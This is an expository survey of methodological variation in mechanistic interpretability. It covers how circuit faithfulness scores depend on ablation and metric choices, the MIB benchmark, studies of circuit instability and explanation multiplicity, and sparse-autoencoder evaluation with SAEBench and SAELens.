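The most troubling result was a median score well over 100% when edges were ablated at the positions the circuit specifies. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version tests their hypothesis most directly. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the ablation removes components that work against the correct answer. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit less if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

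The order of averaging matters too. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which here gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Dividing first and then averaging the shares gives 125%. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name. If the full model's difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, that prompt would score 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on a few IOI prompts. Averaging first avoids such outliers, but it can hide errors that cancel. In the example, the circuit is wrong by a factor of two on both prompts, yet its score of 80% looks like a fairly good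 match.

A third case, from a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, shows why the replacement value can matter so much. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about a third, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy was 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport and the patch inserted the wrong answer. The circuit alone also scored 0% under this ablation. This doesn't refute the original study, which was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact.

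### When the ablation defines the circuit

These results could simply mean that some ablations are worse than others. To check, Miller and colleagues used Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so researchers know the correct algorithm in advance.

One such model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. An edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the only information the head uses from it is each token's position. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

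1. If a researcher replaces the edge's activation with zeros, the position information disappears and the model fails. The edge is necessary.
2. If the researcher uses the activation from another string, the position information is the same as before, because the third token is third in every string. The model still works, so the edge is unnecessary.

Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, their automated method of finding circuits, and two other methods on this model. The methods used resampling or approximations to it, but the answer key contained the edges that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and replaced the answer key with the one for resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

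"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" concludes that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation is part of the task. In indirect object identification (IOI), a circuit tested with zero ablation must include everything the model needs, including the components that make it expect a name. If activations outside the circuit are instead replaced with their averages over three-name sentences, that expectation is preserved, and the circuit only has to pick between the names.

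This argument explains some of the variation better than the rest. Zero ablation and resampling correspond to different questions, and both answers can be right. An average over seven sentences and one over a hundred estimate the same quantity, and the larger sample gives the better estimate. The order of averaging falls in between, since a researcher could want either the typical match on a prompt or the overall match, but would have to say which.

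Miller and colleagues released their code as AutoCircuit, a library for patching edges in TransformerLens models. It supports average, zero and resample ablations, and it ran ACDC much faster than the official code did on a small two-layer model. Even this comparison required a choice of convention. The two programs count edges differently, so Miller and colleagues had to compare proportions instead of totals. They recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified and describing the exact procedure. For most of the remaining choices, they think there is often no clearly correct answer.

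### Reasons for a convention

Others have been more willing to recommend particular settings. Zhang and Nanda had published experiments the year before on how to corrupt a prompt and how to measure the effect.

Some earlier researchers had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. On the IOI task, they found signs that noise disrupts the model's ordinary workings as well as removing information. The name-mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name, but with noise on the repeated name, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then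 recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a token swap. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping whenever a suitable token exists. They call their evidence tentative, and their largest model had about 6 billion parameters.

Zhang and Nanda argue against using probability as the metric because it can miss heads in the IOI circuit that make the correct name less likely. In the corrupted run, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of at least 0.027. One harmful head lowered the probability by 0.022, nearly three quarters of the possible fall, and still went undetected. They did detect it with the logit difference, which has no such floor. The limit on probability is arithmetical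 and applies to any model in which corruption leaves the correct answer with almost no probability, so the argument is stronger than a result from a few tasks would be.

Zhang and Nanda tested only the direction that TransformerLens' helpers use. The Alignment Forum post *how to think about activation patching* calls the choice of direction a "surprisingly subtle detail", and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two small circuits. In the first, component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Damaging either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so patching in that direction identifies both. In the second circuit, C needs only one of A and B, so restoring either repairs a corrupted run, but damaging either in a clean run has no effect because the other is enough.

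A researcher who uses only the helpers' standard direction can therefore miss components that depend on each other. How often this matters depends on how common such structures are in real models. At least the second kind occurs in GPT-2 small, where backup heads partly replace a name-mover head when researchers ablate it. Heimersheim and Nanda, who describe their paper as advice from experience, recommend comparing several metrics and say they "personally trust" the logit difference the most when the metrics disagree.

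Heimersheim and Nanda note that the correct token's logit alone is a less misleading metric if the residual stream and the logits have a mean of zero, which they call the "default in TransformerLens". That was true in 2024, but models loaded through TransformerBridge no longer have these zero means by default.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) goes further and fixes the choices for everyone who submits a method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a set of tasks, models and scoring rules for comparing methods. Its 23 authors include developers of both nnsight and pyvene. They write that metrics for circuits are "largely not standardized" and that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc.

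The benchmark has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models are GPT-2 small, three larger ones, and one that the team trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement activations. Mueller and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the view that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so two methods are comparable only if they use the same counterfactual.

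They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 2, and the fully ablated model −4, because the counterfactual prompt favours the other name. Then *f* = 6/8 = 75%. The formula that Miller and colleagues used for the IOI circuit would give 2/4 = 50%.

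The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve to avoid choosing one size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and reproducing everything the model does, including its mistakes. If *f* were 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, as it is for the full model, but CMD would be 0.5.

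Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Each is an area that weights every proportion of edges equally, so circuits with up to a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the score. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand may care most about these small circuits. A method that recovers nothing until it includes half the model, and then improves steadily, has a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random circuits scored.

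Mueller and colleagues justify their choice of logit difference in a footnote, writing that no metric is perfect and that they follow Zhang and Nanda, who recommended it on empirical grounds. This counts as methodological agreement because others can check the reasons. But Zhang and Nanda's experiments were about finding single components, and scoring a whole circuit is a different use. The argument about additive contributions probably carries over, though a circuit can match one logit difference while getting the rest of the output wrong.

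Mueller and colleagues justify replacing activations with counterfactual ones by arguing that components then take only values they would really have. Their results can't confirm that this is the best ablation, because they also used it for scoring. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast approximate method of finding edges had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it searched with averages. They say they expected this because the counterfactual search more closely resembles the test.

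A second track tests methods for finding a variable inside a model and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best among the methods tested.

### Later practice

The benchmark soon became the basis of a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report only three teams in the circuit track and one in the other. They found no clear winner among the circuit methods because the ranking depended on the metric. One entry for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD. No single set of circuits can get both scores, since an area of 2.43 under the curve means the curve is on average at least 1.43 away from the line at 1. The entry must have used different circuits for the two scores, presumably by favouring helpful components for CPR. So even when a benchmark fixes the prompts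 and the ablation, "the circuit" for a task depends on what the researcher wants it for.

Some later papers use the benchmark's measures as intended. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for a new method and takes the competing methods' scores from the original paper instead of rerunning them. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) instead adapts CPR by taking absolute values to count a circuit's effect regardless of direction, so a circuit that pushes the model the wrong way can score as well as one that pushes it the right way. The paper also tests whether its circuits are necessary using zero ablation, a method that Heimersheim and Nanda consider less principled than using an average.

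The logit difference has caught on more widely. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses it by default in its experiments. It also reports negative faithfulness scores instead of rounding them up to zero, on the grounds that "the sign carries information". The recommendation against noise seems to have been easy to follow. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because the model sometimes gives the right answer despite it.

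Researchers have been slower to test circuits at the same level of detail they use to specify them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, write that most studies still evaluate by source node. If a circuit includes one edge from a head, such a test keeps all of that head's outgoing edges. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task and found that testing by source node gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected edges.

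In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, the stricter edge-level ablation raised the score. Makou and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on copying. These results are compatible because the extra edges can carry signals that either help the model or work against the correct answer. So a reader who knows only that a paper tested nodes can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

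## One library under thousands of reasonable settings

Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by changing one choice at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in nearly every combination, but kept the model (GPT-2 small), the task (IOI) and the library (AutoCircuit) fixed. It therefore measures how far two analysts can disagree when they use the same software.

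Mahale's motive is legal. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system", and a circuit could supply part of that description. Software for this already exists, such as Glassbox, which finds circuits in models loaded through TransformerLens and drafts the documents. Mahale argues that a filed circuit is useful only if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would file a compatible one.

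### The grid

Each combination of choices is a specification, and it leads to a circuit in two steps:

1. AutoCircuit uses gradients to estimate how much patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would change the output. The estimates depend on the discovery objective (the quantity whose gradient the code takes), the ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the prompt variant, and a random seed that selects the prompts.
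2. An evaluation metric and a threshold determine how many edges to keep, from 10 to 10,000.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation. Five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts, which come from four sources, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and source. With seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, that makes 1,540 discovery runs. Four metrics and three thresholds turn these into 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

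Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

### From circuits to statements

A short program turns each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file. Mahale did not use a language model for this because its variation would have mixed with the variation in the circuits. The main version of the statement describes which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements.

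The flip rate is the proportion of pairs of specifications that give different statements. If *N* is the number of specifications and *n*꜀ is the number that give statement *c*, the flip rate is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Suppose three specifications give "early, distributed" and two give "late, sparse". Of the ten possible pairs, four agree and six differ, so the flip rate is *F* = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. The practical maximum is about 89%, which would occur with nine equally common statements and many specifications.

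Mahale's result was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, below the 80% agreement that Mahale's most lenient criterion requires for a statement to be fit to file. Vaguer statements did better but still failed. The vaguest, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, had only two possible values and flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

Mahale then calculated what the flip rate would be if every analyst made the same decision on one of the seven choices:

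| Choice that everyone shares | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 (one crashed) | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The flip rate is still 70.1% among analysts who share an ablation, so a shared default for the ablation would do little to make their statements agree. Miller and colleagues argued that the ablation is part of the task, so two analysts with different ablations may both be right about different questions. That is a fair objection to pooling all the specifications, but differences in ablation explain little of the disagreement.

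The table fixes one choice at a time, but a standard could fix all of them, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does for its entrants. Analysts would then report the same result because they had run the same experiment, so their agreement would not be evidence that the settings were right.

### Early or late layers

The two most common statements, "early, distributed" (41.1% of specifications) and "late, sparse" (28.5%), refer to opposite ends of the network. Mahale writes that they contradict each other.

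Much of this split comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same statement, which must have been "early, distributed" because no other statement for large circuits occurred often enough to account for all of them. These circuits supply about three quarters of all attributions to early layers. But a circuit with 10,000 edges contains 31% of the model's edges and probably involves nearly every attention head and MLP, so the dominance of one group of layers is weak evidence of where the model does the task.

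When the circuit is sparse, the statement names late layers about three quarters of the time, probably because the edges with the largest effects come from the name-mover heads, near the end of the network. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described also needs the duplicate-token heads in early layers, so the two statements may describe different parts of one mechanism, but a regulator who received only one would still be misled.

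Size also affects the comparison of the circuits themselves. Mahale measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and reports a median overlap of 4% across pairs. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their overlap to 4%. Even if the smaller circuit always lay entirely inside the larger one, the median would be just 5%. The average is more informative. It is 14%, about half of the 29% that complete nesting would give.

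Mahale's strictest test compares only circuits of equal size and removes size from the statement, leaving only the layers. The flip rate falls to 27.1%, but this average includes the largest circuits, which never flip. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, the layers in the statement differ for about 45% of equal-sized pairs. Disagreement about location is therefore common among circuits small enough for a person to study.

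The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explains 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric explains only 0.7%. But the metric affects the statements most, so standardizing the settings that change the circuits most would not solve the problem.

### Which settings are reasonable

The result assumes that a competent analyst could defend every published option, and the objective that crashed makes this doubtful. AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* documentation lists an `mse` option, which calculates the mean squared error between the model's scores and the stored answers. This matches the error that Mahale describes. In IOI, the stored answers are presumably token numbers, which are arbitrary labels, so the calculation would be meaningless even if it ran. The option was probably written for models that output numbers, such as the compiled Tracr models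 that Miller and colleagues tested.

Mahale treats the crash as a sign of immature tools. The crash also shows that a library can include an option that doesn't suit the task. If some of the other options are unsuitable too, the flip rate includes disagreements that careful analysts would never have. The function has a default for the ablation (activations from another input) but none for the objective, so users have to choose an objective themselves.

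Discarding specifications also skews the results, because the threshold rejected far more under some metrics than others. It rejected only 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance suffers without the circuit, but 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. In practice, an analyst who got no circuit would change the settings and try again, so the mix of circuits that people report could be quite different.

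Mahale also designed the rule that produces the statements. Ten other versions of the rule, nine with different size categories and one without size, gave flip rates between 57% and 77%, so the exact categories matter fairly little. None of the ten versions changed how the program decides which layers dominate.

When Mahale drew edges at random and compared circuits of equal size, the statements flipped in 42.3% of pairs, against 27.5% for the discovered circuits, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Their advantage is largest at 20 edges, where the statements flipped in 66% of random pairs and 34% of discovered pairs. At 1,000 edges the advantage reverses. A random circuit of that size touches all 156 heads and MLPs and always produces the same statement, while statements from the discovered circuits still flip about half the time.

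Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because AutoCircuit lacks some defensible ablations. But adding specifications could also lower the rate, if most of them produced the statement that is already most common. The largest uncertainty is that the study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a repeat on Pythia-160M, with success criteria fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

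### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues found this when they extracted circuits for their copying task using common tokens, rare tokens and tokens in between. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization". Tests on small transformers they had trained to use two separate rules showed that their method could detect real differences.

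If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the flip rate would only show which of several equivalent circuits each specification happened to produce. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Mahale's value was 0.015, and the paper concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

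This is weaker evidence than it looks. Average accuracy was 51% at one end of the range and 95% at the other. If a prompt counts as correct when the right name scores higher than the wrong one, 51% is about what guessing would give, and two circuits that perform at chance will make unrelated mistakes whichever edges they contain. At 95%, there are few mistakes to compare, and two incomplete versions of one mechanism could easily fail on different prompts. Makou and colleagues ran a more direct test because they also swapped internal activations between inputs.

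The two studies don't conflict, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the input tokens, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

Mahale had also predicted that statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. Overall, they differed more by 33 percentage points, above the 10 required for the prediction to hold. But the prediction failed at six of the ten circuit sizes, and at five of those six the behaviour differed more. Mahale reports both results and warns that the overall figure alone would be misleading.

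### Variation from the prompts

The seed made almost no difference in Mahale's grid, but other researchers have found that circuits change considerably with the choice of prompts. These results use different measures, and a circuit can lose many edges while keeping the same dominant layers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. An edge's importance is its average effect over all prompts for a task, but researchers see only some of them. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. When researchers then select the top edges, small changes in the averages produce different circuits.

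The study repeatedly drew new samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts and extracted a circuit from each. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may have changed the circuits more than replacing the prompts did because a sample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, and so carries less information. The paraphrasing average also covers only two of the three tasks.

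Changing the method's settings could alter a circuit almost completely, though some of these comparisons are less worrying than they look. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the method produced IOI circuits with only 3 to 12 edges, so a difference of one or two edges could greatly change the overlap. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so a researcher would have good reason to reject them before asking whether they were stable.

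Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit the evidence equally well. Using more prompts can reduce instability but not non-identifiability.

A better scoring method can help too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identifies a flaw in EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates an edge's importance while gradually changing the corrupted input into the clean one. Suppose this happens in two steps. In the first, the output is sensitive to an activation (a gradient of 10), but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation rises by 2, but the output no longer depends on it (a gradient of 0). EAP-IG multiplies the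 total change by the average gradient and gets 2 × 5 = 10. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies within each step and gets 10 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, which is correct because the change in the activation never affected the output. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits were generally at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts changed.

CEAP did not remove the differences between prompt templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore match none of them well. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms and that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task. The claim about redundant algorithms needs more evidence, since Makou and colleagues showed that circuits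 with different edges can do the same computation. In one case, however, patching the same circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt and singular verbs on another.

In a third kind of variation, a generally faithful circuit gets extreme scores on a few prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this "largely benign"; Miller and colleagues had also found it. On one prompt, the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on such prompts, so the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by the full model's very small effect.

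### Keeping only the stable parts

Another response is to drop the edges that change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the set of prompts, and delete each prompt from each copy with probability *p*.
2. Run the discovery method on every copy.
3. Keep an edge if the method selects it in more than a proportion τ of the copies, with a margin for sampling error. Leave out all the others, including those for which the vote is too close.

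With 99.9% confidence, the decision on every edge that passes the vote, in either direction, would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, their usual settings for image models, *r* is only 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would raise it to 59 but leave the discovery method very little data in each copy.

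On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. Anani and colleagues chose the best *p* and τ for each language task, which gave their method some advantage.

The guarantee covers only changes to the set of prompts. In Mahale's grid, the closest equivalent to the prompt set is the seed, and sharing a seed lowered the flip rate by 0.1 percentage points. Two analysts with different metrics or ablations could each obtain a certified circuit and still file different statements. Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would pass easily.

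*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to analysts' settings. The method prunes one attribution graph with several pairs of thresholds and keeps only the connections that survive every time. With nine pairs, the pruned graphs had an average Jaccard index of about a third. The surviving circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined. Patching the surviving circuits' features from one prompt into another moved the output 57% as far as patching every feature in the combined graphs. Patching the same number of random features moved it 20% as far.

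If each setting's thresholds are stricter than the last's, the connections that survive every setting are just those that survive the strictest. Parekh avoids this by making some settings strict about features and lenient about connections, and others the reverse. Applying the same approach to Mahale's grid would require comparing circuits from different metrics and ablations. Because those circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, at most 10 edges could survive in all of them.

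Peer reviewers could also require papers to report stability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool could confirm that a paper reports its overlap across resamples or its flip rate, but somebody would still have to decide which settings to include in the calculation.

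## SAELens configurations, metrics and catalogue

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLPs, but a single head or MLP can do several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore first split activations into finer units, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, is a library for training, sharing and using SAEs.

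The format of a saved SAE is pure convention, but some of the training settings and quality measures that SAELens standardises may be better than others.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values *h*, and a decoder turns *h* back into an approximation *x̂*. The basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, is

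*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Dh* + *c*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁.

The first term is the squared error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature values, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation.

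An invented SAE for activations of two numbers has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions. The encoder's biases are −1, −1 and −5, and the decoder has no bias. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 1 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 5 = 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3).

| Activation | Feature values | Approximation | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean, (3, 3) |
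|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2, 3, 0 | (2, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (6, 0) | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) | 1 | 18 |
| (0, 5) | 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 1 | 13 |

### The usual measures

L0 is the average number of active features per token. In the example, it is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.3.

A dead feature never activates, so it is wasted capacity. The third feature here is dead, even though five times its direction would reproduce (3, 4) exactly.

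Explained variance compares an SAE's errors with the spread of the activations. Suppose three activations have squared errors of 2, 1 and 1, and squared distances from the mean of 1, 18 and 13. The totals are 4 and 32, so the SAE explains 1 − 4/32 = 87.5% of the variance. Some code instead divides each squared error by its own squared distance and then averages the three ratios. The average is 0.71, so the explained variance falls to 29%. Both SAELens and SAEBench have used this second formula, which gives a lot of weight to activations near the mean. Miller and colleagues found the same problem with circuit scores. On real activations the two formulas usually rank SAEs in the same order, but their values can't be compared with each other.

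The last measure is the effect on the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's approximation, lets the model finish, and computes

(*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀),

where *H* is the normal loss, *H*\* the loss with the SAE, and *H*₀ the loss when the activation is all zeros. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives these figures for an SAE that Google trained on the residual stream of its Gemma 2 2B model. The losses are 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, so the score is 9.39/9.50 = 0.99. The same SAE has an L0 of about 80 and explains 75% of the variance.

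A score of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline that scores 0 is so poor. Guessing at random among the about 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.5, a large increase, would still score 0.95.

### SAEBench

Most papers proposing a new kind of SAE have reported that it approximates activations better at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could approximate activations perfectly with one active feature per token. It would only need a separate feature for every activation, so nobody would learn anything from it.

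Feature absorption is a more realistic failure. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the second feature's direction already includes information about the letter, the SAE can leave the first feature off, which lowers L0 without reducing accuracy. The first feature then seems to detect words that start with S but misses an arbitrary few.

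SAEBench is a set of eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains in sparsity and accuracy did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first few thousand features can approximate the activation without the rest. It was slightly less accurate than the leading designs, but at ordinary values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Above an L0 of 200, it often had no advantage.

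The training recipe also mattered. In a blog post about the beta version of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the basic ReLU design suffered relatively little from absorption. After they improved its training code, it had the most absorption of any design. They now think the earlier result was due to many dead features.

Karvonen and colleagues use the phrase "practical performance" for these measures, which is generous for some of them. Two of the measures test whether removing a few features changes small classifiers in the intended way. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, and checks whether removing gender features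 improves the classifier.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench and calls it the "de-facto standard". The audit tested its measures in three ways:

- Chanin ran them five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. TPP with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference meant anything.
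- Chanin followed SAEs through training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR got worse as training went on.
- Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. On SCR, 11 of them beat a perfect SAE that had been given the true features.

Matryoshka's five wins include TPP and SCR, so the case for it is weaker than it looked in 2025. Some of the disagreement between measures may also be noise. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, the measures' rankings were almost independent. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the four SAEs, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructs its input. Most of the dependable scores are therefore of a kind that Karvonen and colleagues had found predicted the other measures poorly.

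SAEBench's defaults make this noise easy to miss. According to SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, each test comes with a file of recommended settings, and Neuronpedia's results page lists a random seed of 42 for multiple tests. A fixed seed makes scores reproducible, which was one of the benchmark's aims, but it doesn't show how much they would change with another seed.

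In automatic interpretability scoring, one language model describes a feature and another scores the description. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in this procedure dominated the variation in scores, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable.

### Configuration, file and catalogue

To train an SAE, a SAELens user fills in a configuration object. The first full example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* includes these settings:

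| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `model_name` | `tiny-stories-1L-21M` | The language model |
| `hook_name` | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | Where in the model the SAE reads activations |
| `d_in`, `d_sae` | 1,024 and 16,384 | Length of the activation; number of features |
| `l1_coefficient` | 5 | λ, the weight on sparsity |
| `training_tokens` | About 123 million | How much text the SAE trains on |
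| `context_size` | 256 | Length of each piece of text, in tokens |

The hook name is a TransformerLens name, and an SAE is useless without it because its features only make sense for activations from that hook point. To share an SAE on Hugging Face, users upload its weights and a `cfg.json` file containing its settings. The developers advise naming the SAE's folder after the hook point.

Anyone can load an SAE with `SAE.from_pretrained` by giving a release and an identifier. This works for SAEs in the library's catalogue and for any that SAELens users have uploaded. SAELens also accepts custom loaders for SAEs from other software. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), when contributors added Temporal SAEs, a new type, in October 2025, they renamed the weights to match the library's naming and compared the results with those from the original code.

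TransformerLens names have spread through the catalogue to SAEs developed elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2024) built its own tool, Mishax, for much of the work behind its Gemma Scope SAEs, but Neuronpedia lists the Gemma Scope SAE described above under `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`.

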